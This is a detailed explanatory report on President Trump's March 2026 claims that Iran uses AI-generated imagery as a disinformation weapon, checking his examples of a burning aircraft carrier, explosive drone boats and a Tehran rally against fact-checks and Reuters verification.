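# Trump's accusation that Iran uses AI as a disinformation weapon

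## What Trump said, and the war in which he said it

On 15 March 2026, two weeks into the American and Israeli war on Iran, President Donald Trump accused Iran of using artificial intelligence as a "disinformation weapon" and accused Western news organisations of knowingly helping. He first made the accusations on Truth Social, his social media platform, and repeated them to reporters on his plane that evening. He raised the subject again at the White House the next day, and on 19 March his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, made a version of the charge at a Pentagon briefing. The four statements overlap, but the examples and the alleged role of journalists change from one to the next.

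### The war and its first fakes

The war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, the tanker route out of the Persian Gulf. On 5 December, nine months into the war, PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile as leaders at Doha Forum* (2026) reported that it had no end in sight. The two governments signed a memorandum in June but have not made peace, and the US is blockading Iran's ports. Iran refuses to negotiate over its seven conditions for reopening the strait, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

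Fake images of the fighting appeared on the first day. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, described two that came from Iranian official or state-controlled accounts. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodied backpack and linked it to the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. The bombing itself was real, and officials put the dead at more than 170, most of them children. Preliminary investigations pointed to an American strike. The *Tehran Times*, a state-controlled newspaper, shared an AI-generated image that purported to show an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian strike. By 2 March PolitiFact was also debunking videos of a supposed missile hit on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, which became Trump's main example. Iranian state media had already shared an AI-generated picture of a downed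 F-35 fighter during the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025.

Some of the false material came from outside Iran. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Tuquero that he had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, some of them apparently for money. Inside Iran, the government had imposed an internet blackout, and on 10 March its spokesperson said that access would go to "those who can carry our voice further". Trump's accusation had some basis, because official Iranian accounts had already passed off AI-generated pictures as photographs of the war, but it went well beyond that.

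### Disinformation and the words around it

Trump used the word "disinformation" for everything he complained of, but researchers use it more narrowly, alongside three other terms that people often confuse with it.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, regardless of the intent of the person spreading it. Someone who believed the backpack picture and passed it on was spreading misinformation. Disinformation is false information spread by someone who knows it is false and means to deceive. Tuquero's example is an official government account that posts an AI-generated image to make people think it shows a real incident.

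Propaganda is slanted messaging that serves a cause or a state, and it may be true, false or mixed. Iran's state media, which report in Farsi, Arabic and English, mostly produce propaganda. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies online manipulation, told Tuquero that they mix in disinformation only occasionally. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion through concealed means, such as fake accounts or disguised news sites. In March Linvill's research group identified a network of about 60 accounts with links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the main force protecting Iran's government. Its operators posed as Latina women from Texas and people from the British Isles, among others, and switched to pro-government messages after the strikes of 28 February.

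The distinctions matter for judging Trump's picture of Iran as a country that simply makes things up. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab told Tuquero that the material Iran plants covertly is biased "but it is rarely wholly invented". He called that a serious problem, but a different one from disinformation as most people understand the word. The distinctions also matter for the press, because an editor who ran a fake in good faith would have spread misinformation. Trump made the worse allegation that editors knew the material was fake.

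### The post on Truth Social

Trump opened the post by calling Iran a "Master of Media Manipulation and Public Relations". He wrote that the country was weak militarily but good at "feeding" false information to a "very appreciative Fake News Media". He then wrote the sentence that made the headlines: "Now, A.I. has become another Disinformation weapon that Iran uses, quite well". The word "another" makes AI an addition to an old habit, and a good part of the post after that sentence is about newspapers and broadcasters.

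His first example was what he called "Kamikaze Boats", drone boats packed with explosives and steered into ships. He wrote that Iran had shown phony ones attacking ships at sea, "but these Boats don't exist". He then turned to five American refuelling planes, "supposedly struck down and badly damaged", and blamed the story on "The Wall Street Journal's false reporting, and others". He said all five were in service except one, which would soon be flying again. He also said that buildings and ships shown on fire were not on fire, and that this was fake news "generated by A.I."

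Trump's last and longest claim was about the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln. He wrote that Iran, "working in close coordination with the Fake News Media", had shown the ship "burning uncontrollably in the Ocean", when nobody had even shot at it. "The story was knowingly FAKE", he wrote, and one could say that the outlets that "generated it" should be charged with treason. He also wrote that he was thrilled to see Brendan Carr looking at the licences of some news organisations. Carr chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations.

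It is unclear from the post whom Trump accuses of making the fakes. He writes that Iran "shows" the burning carrier, but that media outlets "generated" the story about it. A few lines later, he writes that the only battles Iran wins are those it creates through AI, with "Corrupt Media Outlets" distributing them. The post could mean that Iran makes the fakes and the press spreads them, or that the press also makes some of them.

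### Aboard Air Force One

Trump spoke to reporters that evening on the way back to Washington. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2026), places the exchange in the press cabin at 7:59 p.m. The full transcript is in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026).

Before bringing up AI, Trump talked about the fighting and his effort to get other countries to help police the Strait of Hormuz, and he said that Iran badly wanted to negotiate. When a reporter pointed out that Iran's foreign minister had denied this earlier in the day, Trump referred to his post, using the charge of disinformation as a reason not to believe the denial.

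He again denied that the carrier had been hit ("It was never attacked. It was never burning"). He said the *Journal* had reported all five planes as "essentially destroyed", when four had no damage and one had slight damage. In the post he had called the boats phony without quite saying that AI had made them, but now he said, "it's AI generated. It's fake." He argued that you could almost tell by looking at them, that American forces would have hit the boats if they existed, as they hit other boats, and that nobody had seen them.

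Trump's claim about the rally was new. A reporter asked him why Iranians had not risen against their government, as he had urged them to do. He answered that the government shot protesters, at least 32,000 by his figure, and that he understood why people stayed at home. He then added that the Iranians had shown about 250,000 people in a square professing their love for Khamenei, by whom he seems to have meant the new leader, Mojtaba. He said the event, three or four days earlier, was "totally AI generated" and "never took place".

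Trump told the reporters that he had seen the pictures himself and that they had surprised him, because he knew how much Iranians hated their leaders. He said he had found out only "today" that the rally was a fake, so by his own account he had believed the pictures until a few hours earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his charge, because he also said that the media had known all along.

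A few minutes later Trump asked one of the journalists in front of him, whom he called Jeff, whether he had known that the rally was fake. The reporter began to answer that he had seen the reporting, but Trump cut in that he had written and talked about it, "and you knew it was fake". The reporter said he had not known. "You know it. You know it", Trump replied. His only argument was about Iranian public opinion. He said anybody who knew the country would know there were not 250,000 people willing to stand and praise Khamenei, but he gave no evidence of what this reporter had seen or believed.

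### The White House, and then the Pentagon

The next day Trump hosted a board meeting of the Kennedy Center, Washington's national arts centre, in the East Room and took questions. The official text is GovInfo's *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). Trump repeated the accusation when a reporter asked what a deal with Iran would look like. He said the Iranians were talking to his people, whatever they might say in public. He called Iran "a country based on disinformation" and said it was now "using disinformation plus AI".

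He also said he had not known this about Iran "until recently", although his post the day before had described Iran's reputation as long established. His first administration knew of it. Tuquero recalls that the State Department set up an Iran Disinformation Project in 2018 to expose false messaging from Tehran, and shelved it a year later after the project's Twitter account attacked journalists, activists and academics. Trump's second administration has closed the State Department centre behind that project and an FBI task force on foreign influence.

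In the East Room, Trump brought up the boats and the carrier again. He now said he had phoned a general, who told him nobody had fired on the carrier. His post had mentioned burning buildings only in passing, but now he specified high-rises in Tel Aviv and buildings in Qatar and Saudi Arabia. "They weren't hit", he said. "It was all AI". He may have had particular fake clips in mind, but as a general denial his claim is wrong. On the first day of the war, an Iranian strike on a residential area of Tel Aviv killed a woman and injured 27 other people. Trump himself said later in the same session that Iranian missiles had hit Qatar and Saudi Arabia, among other countries. In his answer about AI, he did not mention the rally or the refuelling planes, or accuse the press of anything.

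Hegseth addressed the subject on 19 March, in the briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). When a reporter asked about Iran's internet blackout, Hegseth said that the government in Tehran was trying to pass off AI-generated pictures as real. He added that American journalists sometimes "fall for" them, and gave the Abraham Lincoln on fire as his example. This is a different charge from Trump's, because a person who falls for a fake does not know that it is one. Earlier in the same briefing, though, Hegseth had called reporters "dishonest and anti-Trump" and said that they wanted the president to fail.

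In the post and on the plane, Trump had described a deception that reached Americans through their own media. Hegseth instead said Iran made the images "to lie to their own people", though he conceded that the blackout kept most such messages from reaching them. Brooking wrote to Tuquero that same day that the White House seemed increasingly set on linking any setback in the war to Iranian disinformation.

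### Three examples or four, and what stood behind them

*Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026), published by Reuters within hours, was the first news agency account. It counted three instances in which Trump alleged that Iran had used AI to mislead the public: the boats, the carrier and the rally. Cai wrote that Trump had accused Western outlets, "without evidence", of coordinating with Iran. The report added that Reuters had verified images of explosive-laden boats apparently attacking two tankers. Iranian state media had claimed a hit on the Abraham Lincoln, but few Western outlets had picked the claim up. A brief search found no Western report with the figure of 250,000, though many organisations, including Reuters, had published photographs of crowds in Tehran.

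It is fair to count three specific AI allegations. The full texts also contain a fourth complaint, about *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting of damage to American refuelling aircraft. Trump never said that anyone had faked a picture in that case, and the Pentagon has first-hand knowledge of any such damage. Yet he mixed this complaint with the AI allegations, and on the plane he spoke in one sentence of fake stories "written by you people" and "generated by AI". The table sets out what each statement contained.

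| | Truth Social, 15 March | Air Force One, 15 March | White House, 16 March | Hegseth, 19 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning carrier | Fake, AI | Fake, AI | Fake, AI | Fake, AI |
| Explosive drone boats | "Phony", do not exist | AI-generated, do not exist | Do not exist | – |
| Refuelling planes | False newspaper report | False newspaper report | – | – |
| Burning buildings | AI | – | AI; Tel Aviv, Qatar, Saudi Arabia | – |
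| Tehran rally | – | AI-generated, never happened | – | – |
| Role of the press | Knows, works with Iran | Knows, spreads it anyway | Not part of the answer | Falls for fakes |

Trump's evidence was thin and varied by example. He had the general's word about the carrier, which is some evidence, since the military knows whether somebody has fired on one of its ships. He relied on how the boats looked in the footage and argued that American forces would have destroyed them if they were real. He said that he had "found out" about the rally but not from whom. He stated the planes' condition as a fact, and as commander-in-chief he was in a position to know it. He gave no source for the claim that journalists were working with Iran, cited no message or meeting, and named nobody involved.

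Trump was no more specific about the coverage and, as Cai noted, did not say which reports he meant. His post named one newspaper, in connection with the planes, but no article or broadcast. Speaking on the plane, he added that ABC and "everybody" had shown the rally. The accusation is awkward to check because one must first work out which pictures he probably saw and where they had run.

### Six claims in one accusation

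Trump's accusation contains six separate claims, and proving one does not prove the others. The bombing of the school in Minab happened, but the backpack picture that an Iranian embassy posted was AI-generated. The fake picture did not mean the bombing was fake, though some people did reason that way about a genuine photograph of the burial site. Iranian state media could also make a false claim about the Abraham Lincoln without any picture, and a stranger in another country could then supply one.

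1. The events did not happen. Nobody hit the carrier, the boats do not exist, no crowd gathered in Tehran, and four of the five planes came to no harm. Verification can settle much of this, that is, establishing where, when and how someone filmed the footage, for instance by matching it to known places and to other recordings.

2. The images are AI-generated, meaning that a generative AI model made them wholly or largely. Old footage with a new caption is something else, and so is a clip from a video game, even if both deceive people just as well.

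3. Iran made or spread them. This is a question of attribution: showing who produced a piece of content, who pushed it, and on whose behalf. An Iranian official who reposts a stranger's fake has spread it without having made it.

4. Western outlets carried them. The test here is whether an outlet presented a fake as real. Many newsrooms showed the burning carrier only in order to tell readers that it was false.

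5. The outlets knew, and worked with Iran. Trump alleged both things, and they need different proof. An editor might publish something he knows to be false without ever having dealt with Tehran.

6. This amounts to treason, or gives the FCC a ground for taking away a broadcaster's licence. Here the question is one of law, and it arises in the form Trump gave it only if the fifth claim is true.

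## The burning aircraft carrier

Of Trump's examples, the burning carrier was the closest to accurate. Iranian missiles did not set the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire, and some of the pictures that seemed to show it burning were AI-generated. But he conflated an official Iranian claim to have hit the ship, old or video-game footage that people passed off as the strike, and AI-generated pictures of a fire. He also claimed that nobody had even shot at the ship, which conflicts with what the US military had said two weeks earlier.

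### Iran's claim and the American denial

On Sunday 1 March, the second day of the war, the Revolutionary Guards said four ballistic missiles had struck the USS Abraham Lincoln. The Express Tribune's *Iran says it targeted USS Abraham Lincoln, US denies claim* (2026) reports that Iran's state news agency, IRNA, carried the statement. The ship was one of two American carriers in the region and the only one fairly close to the Iranian coast.

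US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, replied on X the same day that the claim was a lie and that the Lincoln was still launching aircraft. The next day it denied that Iran had sunk an American carrier and said that the only carrier hit was Iran's own drone carrier, the Shahid Bagheri. In *Video Does NOT Show Iranian Missile Striking Or Sinking U.S.S. 'Abraham Lincoln'*, a fact check for the site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2026) reproduced both statements and found a CENTCOM video of the ship from 1 March that showed no extensive damage.

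CENTCOM has an obvious interest in denying a hit, but other evidence supports its denial. Malashenko pointed out that the Lincoln carries at least 3,000 people. By the end of the third day, the American death toll for the whole war was six. Robert Farley, who teaches national security at the University of Kentucky, told PolitiFact that people on board and on neighbouring ships would have seen such an attack, and no witness came forward. *Trump says USS Lincoln's deployment was 'not nearly long enough'* (Toropin and Madhani, 2026) reports that the carrier was still supporting operations against Iran in mid-August, nearly nine months into a record deployment. That rules out a sinking or crippling damage but not a minor hit, though none of the fact-checkers found evidence of one.

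Iran repeated the claim in different forms. On 13 March it said it had attacked the carrier and other ships with missiles and drones, according to Ahram Online's *Iran says it fired missiles at USS Abraham Lincoln aircraft carrier*. Naval Today's *Trump* (2026) reported a military spokesperson's claim that drones had hit the ship about 340 kilometres from Iranian waters and that it had then retreated more than 1,000 kilometres. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026) reported a claim by the armed forces' general staff that the Lincoln was "neutralized" on 14 March. Trump wrote his post the next day, which may explain why he was still angry about a rumour that fact-checkers had addressed two weeks earlier.

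By 25 March the Iranian navy was claiming much less. L'Orient Today's *Iran military says fired missiles at US aircraft carrier* quoted its statement that its cruise missiles had targeted the carrier and "forced it to change its position". That claim is harder to disprove than a sinking, because carriers change position all the time.

### Whether anyone shot at it

In his post, which the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reproduces in full, Trump wrote that the carrier was "not even shot at" and that "Iran knows better than to do that". But CENTCOM's statement of 1 March refers to missiles being launched: "The Lincoln was not hit. The missiles launched didn't even come close." *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire* (Duke, 2026), another Lead Stories check, gives the complete statement, and the rest of it doesn't change the meaning.

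The second sentence presupposes that Iran launched missiles. It does not give their number, where they fell, or explicitly state that Iran aimed them at the carrier. But the natural reading is that Iran fired at the Lincoln and missed, since there would be little point in saying that missiles had not come close to a ship unless the ship was their target. It would be a stretch to defend Trump's wording by arguing that a missile that misses by a wide enough margin does not count as a shot at anything.

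On 24 March, nine days after the post, Trump himself said that Iran had fired 101 missiles at the Lincoln and that American forces had shot down every one. He was speaking at the swearing-in of his new homeland security secretary (transcript in Senate Democrats, *President Trump Attends the Swearing In Ceremony of Markwayne Mullin*, 2026). Ahram Online wrote that this appeared to contradict the military's earlier statements. The accounts may not conflict, because Trump called the attack recent without giving a date and may have meant one that came after both CENTCOM's denial and his own post. Either way, his account contradicts his argument that Iran knew better than to attack the ship.

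### Old fires and a video game

Several of the fakes were made without AI. The simplest to expose was a 13-second clip of a burning carrier, which an X user posted on 1 March with an Arabic caption saying that four ballistic missiles "were enough for it". Duke found the same clip in a post from 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war, with another false story about an Iranian strike on an American carrier in the Red Sea. Soch Fact Check later reached the same result by searching the web for earlier copies of still frames from the clip.

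The video was already online in June 2025, so it cannot show an event of March 2026. Duke thought it had probably come from Arma 3, a military simulation game whose players can add their own vehicles, weapons and landscapes, but he wrote that he could not determine the source conclusively. Footage from the game has circulated as war news often enough that its developer, Bohemia Interactive, has published advice on how to recognise it.

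Other people used genuine pictures of other ships. On 1 March, a Threads user posted footage with the claim that Iran had sunk the Lincoln. Thai PBS Verify's *Claim of Iran sinking US aircraft carrier* identified it as footage of the 2020 fire aboard the USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship docked for maintenance in San Diego. The footage was still circulating on 13 March, when Alphonso (2026), in *2020 US Navy Ship Fire Shared As Iranian Attack On USS Lincoln*, debunked it for the Indian site BOOM. A Spanish-language post on 3 March showed a photograph of a wrecked flight deck and asked what had happened to "Abraham". Payne (2026), in *Photo Does NOT Show Damage To The Deck*, used a reverse image search to trace the photograph to 1967. It shows repair crews on the USS Forrestal after a fire that killed 134 sailors off Vietnam.

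In November 2024, social media users were sharing an Arma 3 clip and the Bonhomme Richard footage as proof of an attack from Yemen on the Lincoln, according to Full Fact's *Arma 3 clips and old footage shared as attacks from Yemen* (2024). The story that Trump offered as his main example of a new AI weapon was therefore already circulating, with some of the same material, well over a year earlier.

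### The clip that fact-checkers could not place

The most widely seen fake is also the hardest to classify. Tuquero (2026) reported in *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln*, for PolitiFact, that an X post claiming Iranian missiles had sunk the Lincoln in the Persian Gulf had 8 million views by midday on 2 March. She compared the post's clip with Associated Press photographs of the real ship. The real deck has empty space on both sides of the painted runway lines, but the deck in the clip has none on one side. The edge of the deck in the clip is clean, so a missile cannot have blown the missing strip away. The aircraft in the clip also have unrealistic shapes.

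In a clip posted with the same caption, Malashenko saw that what looked like parked planes from a distance later turned into a mass with fused wings. The oldest copy she found, a TikTok post from 28 February, placed the attack in the Red Sea, while news reports placed the Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. The post also came a day before the Revolutionary Guards announced their four missiles, so whoever made the clip was not illustrating that announcement. She could not trace it further because a watermark led to an account with no public posts. Tuquero found an Instagram name on other copies, but that account no longer existed.

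It is unclear whether the video was made with AI. Malashenko could not rule that out, but thought the blurry picture more typical of footage from the game Arma 3, which hoaxers degrade to hide its origin. Tuquero's first article called the video fake without saying how it was made. Ten days later, Tuquero (2026) used it in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* to illustrate how to spot AI-generated imagery. The deck lines prove that the ship is not the Lincoln, but a carrier in a game could have the wrong markings just as easily as one from an AI model. The fused wings point more towards AI, though heavy blurring might produce something similar.

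Malashenko also found no sharper copy of the clip and no footage from another angle. In her guide, Tuquero recommends checking for other angles whenever a video seems to show a major event with many witnesses.

### The pictures that AI did make

The clearest case is a video of a burning ship, which Instagram users shared in March as an Iranian ballistic missile strike on a carrier. *Iran attacks US aircraft carrier?* (Sharon, 2026), a fact-check for the Indian site NewsMeter, traced it to an Instagram post of 27 August 2025 by "Nakroos", an account that advertises AI commercials and short films. The caption described the shot as "10000% ai generated" and part of its creator's experiments with disasters that look real. According to a summary in Particle's *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln*, AFP traced a widely shared clip, made with Google's Veo 2 video model, to an Instagram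 post from the same month, which is probably the same post.

The creator had labeled the video as AI-generated, but about six months later somebody else removed the label and presented the video as footage of a war. The clip was both AI-generated and miscaptioned. The earlier post that Sharon found would have been enough to debunk it even if the fire had been filmed with a camera.

Full Fact checked a still image of the Lincoln on fire that had been shared hundreds of times on Facebook and X. The diamond-shaped mark of Gemini, Google's chatbot, was still in the corner. A reverse image search also found a SynthID watermark, an invisible signal that Google's AI tools embed in their output. SynthID shows that someone generated or edited an image with those tools, so the watermark alone doesn't rule out a real photograph to which someone added the fire. But nobody has presented such a photograph,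 and Full Fact concluded that the whole image was not real.

The evidence that two more videos are AI-generated is weaker. *Video Does NOT Show A Real Fire On Board U.S. Destroyer* (Payne, 2026) examined a YouTube video of 2 March with oddly uniform smoke and distorted aircraft, which an online detection tool rated 100% likely to be AI-generated. *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (Payne, 2026) reported the same score for a different video, which had been online since at least 17 March and recirculated in September as footage of a new strike in the Sea of Oman. These scores are estimates and can be wrong, so they are weaker evidence than a creator's own caption or a watermark.

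| What people shared as the Lincoln | Oldest known copy | AI-generated? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrecked flight deck (photograph) | 1967 | No: the USS Forrestal |
| Ship on fire in port | 2020 | No: the USS Bonhomme Richard |
| 13-second clip | 23 June 2025 | Probably not: apparently Arma 3 |
| "Nakroos" video | 27 August 2025 | Yes, by its creator's account |
| "Sunk" clip, 8 million views | 28 February 2026 | Unresolved: AI or a game |
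| YouTube video | 2 March 2026 | Very likely |
| "Sea of Oman" video | 17 March 2026 | Very likely |
| Still with Gemini mark | Not established | Yes, by its watermark |

Trump never said which of these pictures he had seen. None of the fact-checks shows that the Iranian state made any of them. The accounts named in the fact-checks belong to ordinary users or to people nobody has identified, and the pictures alone cannot show who was behind those accounts.

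### Trump's call to the general

The official transcript from GovInfo records Trump describing, at the White House on 16 March, how he learned that the carrier was not on fire. He said Iran had shown the ship burning, so he called "the General" and asked, "General, what's with the Abraham Lincoln? It looks like it's burning down." By his account, the general answered, "No, it's not burning down. Not a bullet was ever fired at it, sir," and added that the Iranians knew better. Trump said he replied, "This is my first glimpse of AI and what they've done with it."

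Trump did not name the general or say when the call took place. He probably meant General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because Caine is the only general listed in the editors' note to the transcript among the people Trump referred to. The call probably came before the post of 15 March, because the post repeats the general's remark that Iran knows better.

In *Trump fooled by fake AI video*, Sky News US correspondent Stone (2026) took the story as an admission and wrote that it raised serious questions about what the president was absorbing and believing on social media. There are good reasons to read it this way. Trump asked as though the footage might well be real, and he described what he learned as a first glimpse, which suggests that he had not recognised the fake himself. On 1 March, CENTCOM had publicly denied any hit, so if Trump called after that date, he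 had missed his own military's denial.

A more charitable reading is that Trump saw something alarming, asked the person best placed to know, and accepted the answer, as anyone should with such a video. His phrase "it looks like" suggests he hadn't made up his mind. Both readings can be true. He seems to have believed the video enough to make the call, which corrected him about the fire, so "fooled" is fair for the minutes or hours before the call but not for what he believed afterwards.

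All of this depends on Trump's word. Dale noted in *Trump's barrage of false or unproven claims about the Iran war*, a CNN fact-check, that Trump has a long history of recounting private conversations that never took place. At the same event, Trump said a former president had told him he wished he had attacked Iran himself, but aides to all four living former presidents told CNN that the former presidents had not spoken to Trump since the war began. Trump's story about the general is easier to believe, if only because it doesn't make him look especially good.

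Even if the call went exactly as Trump described, it doesn't support all of his claims. The general, as quoted, told him that the ship was not burning and that nobody had fired at it, but said nothing about AI, who had made the footage, or the press. Trump added those parts himself, and if the clip he saw was the one from June 2025, he was probably wrong about the AI.

### Who reported the strike as fact

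No Western news organisation is known to have promoted the fake videos. By 17 March CNN had found only mainstream American outlets debunking them, including PolitiFact, *Newsweek* and *The New York Times*. Because Trump had spoken of treason, Dale asked the White House to name any outlet that had promoted them. A spokesperson, Anna Kelly, sent links to an Israeli, a Turkish and a Saudi outlet. All three had quoted Iranian statements about hitting the ship, and none had carried a fake video.

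Outlets could cover the Iranian claim without endorsing it. The Washington Times (2026) opened its 1 March report with CENTCOM's dismissal and attributed the story of the four missiles to the Revolutionary Guards.

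## The explosive boats that Trump said do not exist

Trump was right that the carrier was not on fire, but wrong that the boats did not exist. Four days before he made that claim, two tankers burned off the coast of Iraq. The owner of one talked to the surviving crew and concluded that two unmanned boats packed with explosives had rammed it. There is some doubt about which weapon was used in that attack, but explosive drone boats had already struck other tankers in the first week of the war.

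### The night of 11 March

The tanker Safesea Vishnu belongs to Safesea Group of New Jersey and sails under the flag of the Marshall Islands. On the evening of 11 March it was anchored in Iraqi waters near Basra, next to the Zefyros, a smaller Greek-owned tanker with a Maltese flag. The crews were transferring naphtha, a highly flammable oil product, from one tanker to the other. Ships must keep still during such a transfer, which makes them easy to hit.

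The manager of the Zefyros told the shipping publication Riviera (2026) that the incident happened at 23:41 local time at the Umm Qasr anchorage. Fire spread over both ships and the water around them. The 28 people on the Safesea Vishnu had no time to lower the lifeboats and jumped into the sea, according to the Reuters report *US-owned tanker attacked near Iraq was hit by unmanned boats* (Baertlein, 2026).

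One of them died. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, identified him as Deonandan Prasad Singh, a 54-year-old engineer from Mumbai. His daughter told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that he had phoned at about 2:36 a.m. to say the ship was on fire. If she was giving Indian time, it was just after midnight in Iraq. The company said he had swallowed seawater and could not be revived, while Indian officials reported severe injuries.

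Iraqi authorities were still searching when they reported that 38 people had been rescued, a figure given in Lloyd's List's *US- and Greek-owned tankers ablaze after Iran claims ‘underwater drone’ strike*. The two companies later accounted for 27 survivors from the Safesea Vishnu and all 23 people from the Zefyros, a total of 50. Iraq suspended operations at its oil ports.

### What the footage can prove

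Cai contrasted Trump's denial with images from Basra that Reuters had verified. Reuters sends its video to broadcasters with notes on what its staff checked, and it did so for two clips from that night.

Reuters' *J006-IRAQ TANQUES DE PETROLEO EN LLAMAS ATAQUE IRANÍ* (2026) covers a video from the media office of Iraq's ports that shows a burning tanker and sailors climbing out of rescue boats. Reuters identified the ship as the Zefyros by comparing its shape with archive pictures. A search found no copies of the video from before 12 March, so it probably didn't show an old fire with a new caption, as several of the supposed pictures of the Abraham Lincoln did. Ship-tracking data placed the Zefyros and a second tanker in Iraqi waters. Two Iraqi port officials confirmed the ships' names, and Iraq's oil export authority said in a statement that both had come under attack there.

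The other clip, covered in Reuters' *J062-IRAK EXPLOSION PETROLERO* (2026), shows the explosion. Although its release by Iranian state television is a reason for suspicion, the ship matched archive pictures and Reuters' own footage from 12 March, and a separate video showed two damaged vessels in the same position. Lowry (2026), writing for the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, traced the widely shared clip to a nearby Greek-owned tanker, whose master watched the explosion and thought nobody could have survived. Iranian television seems to have passed on a bystander's recording.

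None of these checks is conclusive alone. The absence of older copies does not rule out a new fake, and an AI model can imitate a particular ship if someone gives it photographs. Tracking data come from signals the ships send out, and the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues security advice to shipping, warned on 15 March that jamming was creating false tracks across the Gulf (JMIC, 2026). Reuters could not independently confirm when either clip was filmed. But a forger would have had to get the ships, their positions and the damage right, and Reuters' own cameras later recorded one of the same ships.

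Trump judged the footage by how it looked, which is a poor way to assess a fireball filmed at night. There is also ample evidence of the attack apart from the two clips. The Indian embassy in Baghdad announced a death, a salvage company took on a contract to recover the Safesea Vishnu, and three weeks later Singh's family received his body.

Reuters' shot lists for the two clips describe an explosion, flames and a rescue, but no boat, so the evidence for a boat has to come from people who were there or who spoke to them.

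### Who said it was a boat

The most direct account comes from the tanker's owner, Safesea Group. After speaking to the survivors, the company concluded in an early assessment that two unmanned boats had rammed the tanker and set its port side on fire. It called the attack "deliberate and calculated".

India's Directorate General of Shipping, which took an interest because 16 of the crew were Indian, cited preliminary reports of one white unmanned speedboat carrying explosives. It said the boat came from the starboard side. The directorate and the owner may well have relied on some of the same sailors, so their accounts may not be fully independent. They disagree about the number of boats and perhaps the side, which is unsurprising if the crew had only seconds to react in the dark.

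TimesLIVE's *Merchant ships on front lines in Strait of Hormuz, fuel tankers attacked* (2026) reported that Farhan al-Fartousi, who heads Iraq's state ports company, told Reuters that one of the company's boats had picked up 25 people while both ships were still burning. It also reported that a port security official described recovering a body from the water. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Burns in Arabian Gulf After Suspected Drone Boat Strike, One Dead* (2026) reported that Iraqi authorities saw early signs of a drone boat attack. Senior Iraqi officials, who had no obvious reason to invent an Iranian attack, told *The New York Times* that they believed Iran was responsible and were still trying to learn from their Iranian counterparts why it had attacked ships in Iraqi waters.

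On 12 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that the American-owned "Safesea" had been hit after ignoring warnings from their navy. They did not mention the Zefyros. Their claim alone would be weak evidence, because they had also announced hits on the Abraham Lincoln that nobody could confirm. But the Safesea's owner, its crew and the country whose waters it was in all confirmed this attack.

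The reports of explosive boats came from the American owner, the Indian authorities and the Iraqis. The Guards didn't mention boats in their announcement, which would be odd if Iran had made them up to look tough, as Trump claimed.

### Projectiles, boats or an underwater drone

Not everyone agreed on the weapon, as the table shows.

| Who | What hit the tankers | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the Safesea Vishnu | Two unmanned boats with explosives | Surviving crew |
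| Indian shipping directorate | One unmanned speedboat with explosives | Preliminary reports |
| Iraqi security source in Basra | A boat rigged with explosives | Initial belief, investigation under way |
| Manager of the Zefyros | An unknown projectile | Not stated |
| UK maritime agency | Unknown projectiles | Third-party report |
| Iranian state television | An underwater drone | None |
| Revolutionary Guards | Weapon not named | Claim of responsibility |

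The British agency, United Kingdom Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), collects reports from ships in the region and passes on warnings. In its first notice, UKMTO said a third party had reported an "unknown projectile". JMIC used the same description for both tankers in an advisory of 12 March, and in its list of 15 March it still recorded them as struck by a projectile.

In these notices, "projectile" is often a provisional word for something not yet identified. UKMTO also initially reported a projectile in the 1 March attack on another tanker, the MKD Vyom, but announced the next day that an unmanned boat was to blame. JMIC lists that attack as "projectile (USV)", where USV stands for uncrewed surface vessel. The word therefore doesn't rule out a boat in the Basra attack. But the agencies corrected the MKD Vyom entry within a day, and four days after the Basra attack they had made no such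 correction, so they may not have had enough evidence that a boat was involved.

The Iranian version is harder to assess. An underwater drone would also be an unmanned explosive craft, but nobody would see it on the surface, which is hard to reconcile with the Indian report of a white speedboat. State television may have been using the term loosely or presenting a simple weapon as an advanced one. Airwars calls the attack an "airstrike" in its summary, although several of the reports it collected describe a boat.

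Other specialists concluded that the weapon was a surface boat. Blenkey's *Three ships struck in new Iranian attacks* cited the maritime intelligence firm Windward, which attributed the explosions to Iranian "suicide" surface vessels, and Lowry wrote of a "sea drone". One or two explosive drone boats are the most likely explanation of the Basra attack, but this is less certain than the fire, the death or Iran's claim of responsibility.

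### The best case for Trump

Trump didn't identify a clip, so no one can show that the one he meant was real, and he may have seen a fake. According to Kurdistan24's *Trump Accuses Iran of Using AI to Spread False War Footage* (2026), he wrote that the boats were "shooting at various Ships at Sea". Explosive drone boats ram their targets rather than shoot at them, so he may have been describing a different video or may have chosen the wrong word.

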